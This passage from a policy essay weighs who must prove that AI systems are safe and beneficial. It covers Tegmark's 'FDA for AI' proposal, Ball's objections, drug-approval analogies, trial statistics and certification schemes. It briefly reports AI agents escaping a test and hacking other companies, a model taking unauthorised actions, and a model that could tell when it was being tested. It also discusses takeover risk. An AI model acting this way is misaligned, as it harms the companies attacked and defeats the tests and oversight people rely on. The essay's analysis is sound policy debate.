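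Developers can fairly reply that they are legally responsible for what their systems do, while a panel of volunteers is not. That is a reason to limit a panel's powers, but not to remove them entirely. A panel could be allowed to delay a release until the developer had run a trial on a group the panel was worried about. If the panel was wrong, the release would be some months late, but the developer would have the results of the trial. Involving a panel in every small update would be wasteful, so this power fits best where a system might push someone below a floor.

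## Who must prove benefit, and to what standard

The burden of proof determines which side must produce evidence and which side loses if there is none. A developer carries it if a panel can delay a release until the developer has run a trial. Suppose nobody has yet tested an AI maths tutor. A school could buy it now if critics had to show that it harms pupils, but would have to wait if the seller had to show that it helps them.

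Either rule leads to mistakes. Suppose companies offer schools 100 untested AI tutors, of which 70 would help pupils and 30 would set them back. If critics must prove harm, schools can buy all 100 until someone shows which ones do harm. If sellers must prove benefit, and the makers of half the useful tutors can't afford a trial, the rule keeps out the 30 harmful tutors but also 35 useful ones. Which mistake is worse depends on how much the useful tutors help, how much the others harm, and whether anyone can repair the harm.

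### An approval agency for AI

Max Tegmark thinks AI companies should have to prove that their systems are beneficial. In a 2025 podcast debate with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, he proposed a process modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine (transcribed in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). An AI company would run a trial to measure its system's benefits and how often each side effect occurs. Independent experts with no money at stake would then decide whether the system was a net positive for the American people. If the company couldn't convince them, it would have to come back with better evidence.

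A positive total is only one of the three conditions in Ruan's test, so the agency would also have to tell its experts to check for breached floors and for groups that lose badly.

Tegmark thinks lawmakers could set up such an agency without defining superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at practically everything). They would list the harms society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons, and companies would have to show that the risk of each was low enough. He would be happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government.

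He wants more dangerous systems to face more scrutiny. For controllable tools, such as driverless cars or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, he is content for people to learn from mistakes and sue when things go wrong. As in his 2017 essay, he makes an exception for machines that might be uncontrollable because they could do every job better than people, including AI research and building robots.

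This distinction is about control, so it doesn't settle whether a tool is beneficial. Pupils can end up knowing less even with an AI tutor that is fully controllable. The same product can be a tool for one person and a replacement for another, as when a coding assistant helps a programmer and her company stops hiring graduates.

For superintelligence, Tegmark supports a stricter rule. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, calls for a ban on development until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Neither condition requires evidence of benefit, and a majority could want superintelligence but be wrong about what it would do for them.

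The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats both conditions and adds a clause on testing: "Like drugs, chatbots must undergo pre-deployment testing" for increased suicidal thoughts, worsening mental illness, escalating crises and other known harms. Drug makers must also show that a drug works, but the clause doesn't require this of chatbots, so one that did nothing for depressed people could pass. Another principle, that AI should empower its users and not enfeeble them, comes close to requiring that users keep their skills, but the declaration attaches no test to it. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the institute launched the 33 principles on 4 March with supporters ranging from Steve Bannon to the American Federation of Teachers.

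Tegmark has kept to his position since then. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked other companies, he called the incident a "canary in the coal mine" in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. In September, Cirrone's *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (2026) reported that he still wanted an "FDA for AI". Newsbomb's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου* relays, in Greek, his interview with Corriere della Sera, in which he said that AI was already out of control and that companies trapped in a race needed outsiders to stop it. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, also wants companies to have to convince a regulator before release.

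An agency that checked products before release, as this proposal suggests, would have acted too late in the July incident, because OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test. The declaration goes further and asks for outside review before companies develop highly autonomous systems that people may not be able to control. Reviewers would have no trial results at that stage because the system wouldn't exist yet, so they would have to judge the company's plans and its earlier models.

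### Ball's objections

Ball argues that a general system has no single use to test. Aviation regulators check specific claims about an aircraft's parts, such as the materials in a turbine, but nobody has a similar list of claims to check for a model that writes poems, computer code and legal advice. He thinks an AI agency would have power over either nearly everything or very little. Tegmark replied that a regulator can set a target and let companies decide how to meet it. He said that the rules for nuclear reactors require a company to calculate that a meltdown is likely less than once in 10,000 years, but let it choose any design that achieves this.

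That answer works well for a harm the agency can name, but less well for benefit, because an agency can't set one target for a system that tutors one person and provides companionship to another.

Ball adds that nobody can prove a negative, for example that a model will never help to start an epidemic. Tegmark asks for evidence that the risk is acceptably small, not for certainty. A trial may not be able to provide even that evidence for rare disasters.

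Ball also worries about politics. He wouldn't support a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he wouldn't fear the results. He expects a real agency, though, to end up applying other tests, such as whether a model will eliminate jobs, and established interests to use those tests to block change. He imagines a panel with union representatives voting against a future GPT-7 that is good for society but displaces some workers.

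Tegmark agreed that people had signed the Statement for many reasons, including jobs, but said that whether to have standards is a separate question from what they should contain. Ball's fear is still reasonable, because an agency created for one purpose often takes on others. But the panel should count workers' losses when it judges GPT-7, and would be wrong only if it gave them too much weight. Requiring the panel to publish the gains and losses for each group would make that mistake easier to spot.

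Ball would rely more on liability, which already lets people sue a company whose product injures them. Tegmark asked whom the company would pay if everyone were dead. Ball conceded that liability works badly for the largest disasters, since a pandemic might cost $100 trillion and no company could pay that. Liability also works badly for small harms to many people, because the injured person usually has to prove what caused the injury. A pupil who lost 6 exam marks can't show that the tutor was to blame unless somebody has run a trial of the tutor.

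For biological attacks, Ball prefers checks at physical bottlenecks, such as requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. Zvi writes in *AI #196* that the United States had a national policy on this by late November 2026. Screening has an advantage over testing models one at a time because it can stop an attacker whichever AI model he used, but it does nothing against cyberattacks.

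Ball would also place a burden of proof on regulators. He says that every top-down system of regulation locks in assumptions, and that its supporters should have to show it is worth its drawbacks. His example is the FDA, which relies on average results from large groups even though one patient's cancer differs from another's. But he doesn't want to abolish drug testing, and he is open to asking AI companies for guarantees about tests of their models.

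Much of the remaining disagreement between Ball and Tegmark comes from their forecasts. Ball puts the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent. Tegmark thinks the chance of people losing control would be above 90 per cent if companies could legally launch superintelligence without approval.

Ball also expects companies to hold back a model that seems capable of overthrowing the government. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Entrepreneur reports that OpenAI held back a model that had taken unauthorised actions in tests. But Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says OpenAI had released an earlier model, Astra, even though its testers couldn't tell whether it was safe.

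### How far the drug analogy goes

Since 1938, American law has required drug makers to show that new drugs are safe. Around 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence, while in other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring evidence that drugs also work. Like the 1938 law, most proposals for testing AI focus more on showing safety than on showing benefit.

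The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults. An AI agency could likewise approve a maths tutor for thirteen-year-olds instead of a general model such as "GPT-7". Drug makers also test whether a substance is poisonous before they test whether it works. Similarly, the developer of a general model could test it once for dangerous abilities, and each company that built a product from it could then run a trial of that product. This would answer much of Ball's objection that a general system has no single use.

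Proof that a chatbot is beneficial for one use would not cover people who use it for whatever they like. Drugs have a similar problem, because doctors may prescribe them for uses the FDA hasn't approved. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that such uses accounted for about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs. Unlike these patients, who have a doctor, chatbot users usually have nobody to advise them.

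AI products also change faster than drugs. A pill keeps the same formula for decades, while a company may replace the model behind a chatbot before a year-long trial ends. The FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices get some updates approved in advance, but this suits small adjustments better than an entirely new model.

Proving benefit is also expensive. Hinton says that getting a drug approved takes about $1 billion worth of work, which no maker of school software could afford. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs each year. Other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused. Even so, an AI agency would need cheaper trials for products that can do less damage.

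The FDA itself applies a much weaker standard to most medical AI. Companies can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and most AI devices have taken this route. A company may have to test accuracy, but it seldom has to show that patients live longer or recover faster. In 2025 John Lin and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that only three of the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices included patient outcomes.

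An "FDA for AI" that worked like this could clear GPT-7 because it resembled GPT-6, even if nobody had shown that GPT-6 benefited people. Small differences can also add up over a chain of such comparisons, until the newest product has little in common with the one originally tested.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on decision-support software, which gives doctors recommendations about patients. American law exempts some of this software from the rules for medical devices if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that doctors can check the basis for a recommendation themselves. The FDA's 2022 guidance generally required software to offer several options to qualify. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules when software gives a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that analyses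 medical images, such as mammograms, still counts as a device.

As a result, doctors will get some useful tools sooner, but hospitals will have to do more of the checking. That can be hard, as it was with Epic's sepsis tool.

### What clean results can rule out

Even a perfect trial can't exclude a rare disaster. Suppose n people use a chatbot and none of them comes to serious harm. If each person's risk is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a risk as plausible unless it would make the result less than 5 per cent likely, so the highest plausible risk is given by:

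(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| People in the trial, none harmed | Highest plausible risk | People harmed at that risk among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true risk may be far lower than these limits, or even zero. But to limit the plausible harm to one person among its 100 million users, a company would need a trial three times as large as its user base.

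The formula also works only if the trial resembles ordinary use. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. If the tests it recognized are no evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, only 1,500 of 3,000 clean tests count, and the highest plausible risk doubles to 1 in 500.

Another assumption is that each case is independent. Copies of one AI model share the same faults, so a situation that never came up in the trial could make millions of them fail on the same day.

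Drug regulators can tolerate this uncertainty because they keep monitoring drugs after approval, and harmful ones can be withdrawn. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after it went on sale, when a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The withdrawal came too late for some patients but protected later ones. Nobody could withdraw an AI system that had permanently escaped human control.

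Reactor designers can't wait for meltdowns to learn how likely they are, so they calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If a cooling pump fails once in 100 emergencies and its backup also fails once in 100, both fail once in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. If a flood could disable both pumps, the risk is higher than that. Nobody knows the failure rates of the parts of a large AI model, or even which parts to count, so developers can't yet make a similar calculation for a system that might resist control. They need other evidence, such as tested ways to shut the system down and strict limits on what it can access.

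When harm is irreversible, waiting for better evidence can be worth a great deal. Suppose a system would bring benefits worth 10 a year but has a probability q of causing a permanent loss worth 2,000. Waiting a year costs 10. If a year of research would remove nine tenths of the risk, waiting is worthwhile when:

0.9 × q × 2,000 > 10, or q > 0.56 per cent

At Ball's 0.01 per cent, waiting prevents an expected loss of only 0.18 and isn't worthwhile. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover near 50 per cent if companies build AI as fast as they can. At that probability, waiting a year would prevent an expected loss of 900.

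The size of the loss matters too. Someone who also counts future generations might put the loss at 200,000, and then even Ball's probability would justify a year's delay.

This reasoning doesn't justify waiting forever if each year of research removes nine tenths of the remaining risk. If there is initially a 50% chance of losing 2,000, the second year of waiting prevents an expected loss of 90, and the third prevents only 9, which is less than the loss from waiting another year. But if the research achieves nothing, waiting only does harm, so anyone who proposes a delay should say what people will learn from it.

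In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of existential risk from AI too unreliable to inform policy. The estimates range from 0.01 to over 90 per cent, which supports their view. But a government that declines to estimate the risk must still decide whether to allow a system's release, and if it does allow it, it is acting as if the risk were low. Where a mistake could be permanent, missing evidence should count against the developer. A school choosing an AI maths tutor can be less strict, since it can stop using the tutor and teach the lessons again.

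### Resilience and gradual adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should rely less on requiring permission in advance. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view of it as a separate species. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to notice harm and respond.

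Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. For example, when a model is asked to write a polite email telling someone to click on a link, the request often doesn't show whether it came from a shop or a fraudster. An email provider that sees the same message going to thousands of strangers is better placed to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same failures.

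Gradual adoption can also produce evidence. An education ministry could try an AI tutor in 10 schools, then 100, then 1,000, and measure what pupils learned at each stage. If the tutor lowered exam marks, the ministry would probably find out before most pupils had used it. Small early stages would still miss rare harms, as small trials do.

This approach is less convincing for the most advanced systems. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption gave no protection. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and argues that the necessary measures are usually more readily available and less sweeping than people on either side assume. Better computer security would help whether or not the agents had anything like goals. But resilience depends on people being able to recover,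 which might not be possible after an AI takeover.

### What current rules require

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten laws, standards and assessment tools, including the EU's AI Act. It found that eight dealt partly with an AI system's impact, but none required evidence that the system benefits the people it is meant to serve. The paper argues for certification, so its authors had a reason to look for this gap, but the rules themselves support the finding.

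| Rule | Evidence about risk | Evidence about benefit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring | None beyond measures of performance |
| California's law on frontier AI | Published plans and assessments for catastrophic risks | None |
| Connecticut's pilot programme | Outside checks against the state's safety and governance goals | None |
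| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | None reported |
| EU law on medical devices | Clinical evidence of safety | Clinical benefits that outweigh the risks |

The EU has postponed many of its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. These rules require documentation, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risks (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*).

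The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so states have written many of the binding rules. California's law on the most powerful models took effect in January 2026. In June, Connecticut's governor signed a bill creating a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems. In September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord, which the Associated Press describes as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

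Governments can reasonably ask about risk without requiring proof of benefit. In a free country, people may sell novels, board games and advice without proving that anyone will be better off. An official who required such proof would have to decide for everyone what makes a life good. This argument is strong when adults choose a product for themselves and bear the consequences. It is weaker when a court, school or employer imposes an AI system on people who can't refuse it, and weaker still when taxpayers pay for it.

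Medicine is unusual in requiring proof of benefit, partly because people broadly agree on what counts as a benefit. Lawmakers could require such proof in other areas where the aim is clear. For example, they could require evidence that a publicly funded AI tutor teaches pupils something, without deciding what makes a life go well.

### Certifying benefit or leaving it to the market

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification with several levels. A company could earn the lowest level with evidence that many responsible companies already have, such as safety tests and incident records. Higher levels would require stronger evidence that the system improves people's lives in actual use. The certifier would have to be free of conflicts of interest, and the communities affected would help define what counts as a benefit.

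The economic argument comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose half of all AI tutors are worth £100 per pupil, the other half are worth nothing, and schools can't tell them apart. A school will pay at most £50, the average value. If a good tutor costs £60 per pupil to provide, its maker loses money and leaves the market, and schools can then buy only worthless ones. A certificate that identified the good tutors would let their makers charge enough to stay in business.

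The proposal is less practical than it sounds, because the evidence companies already have mostly concerns risk and internal procedures. The lowest certificate would therefore be weak evidence of benefit, though buyers might assume otherwise. Higher certificates would require trials with a comparison group, which few companies run.

LEED, a rating system for green buildings that Papakonstantinou and colleagues offer as a model, lets builders earn points for different features without doing well on every one. In 2013 John Scofield compared office buildings in New York and found that LEED-certified ones as a group used no less energy than the rest, although those with a gold rating did better.

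Certifiers also need a reliable method. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried one on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed people ranging from managers to members of affected communities, and reviewed data and test results. Six experts gave encouraging feedback. But they did not try to show that better procedures lead to better outcomes, so an assessor who found excellent procedures at the housing agency still wouldn't know whether more people had found homes.

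Others would leave the judgement to markets and users. Ball favours treating AI much as governments have treated computers, the internet and software, which spread and improved people's lives without an approval agency. Users know their own purposes, can drop a product that disappoints them, and don't have to wait for an official to recognise an unexpected benefit, such as the help Copilot gave the user with a hearing disability in meetings.

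This works when users can tell what a product has done for them. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. AI products are often credence goods. A user can see whether a translation reads well, but not always how much an AI tutor has taught her, as the Turkish trial showed. Markets also leave out people who neither buy nor use the product.

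Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that a certificate will change little unless buyers care about it. They point to SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how companies protect customers' data, which became almost compulsory because large customers refused to buy from suppliers without it.

Schools could use the same power to ask for evidence of benefit. Fifty schools might agree to buy an AI tutor together, draw lots to decide which classes get it first, and pay half the price in advance. They would pay the other half only if pupils with the tutor did better than those still waiting for it in an exam taken without it. The seller would then lose money if the evidence was missing, and no new law would be needed.
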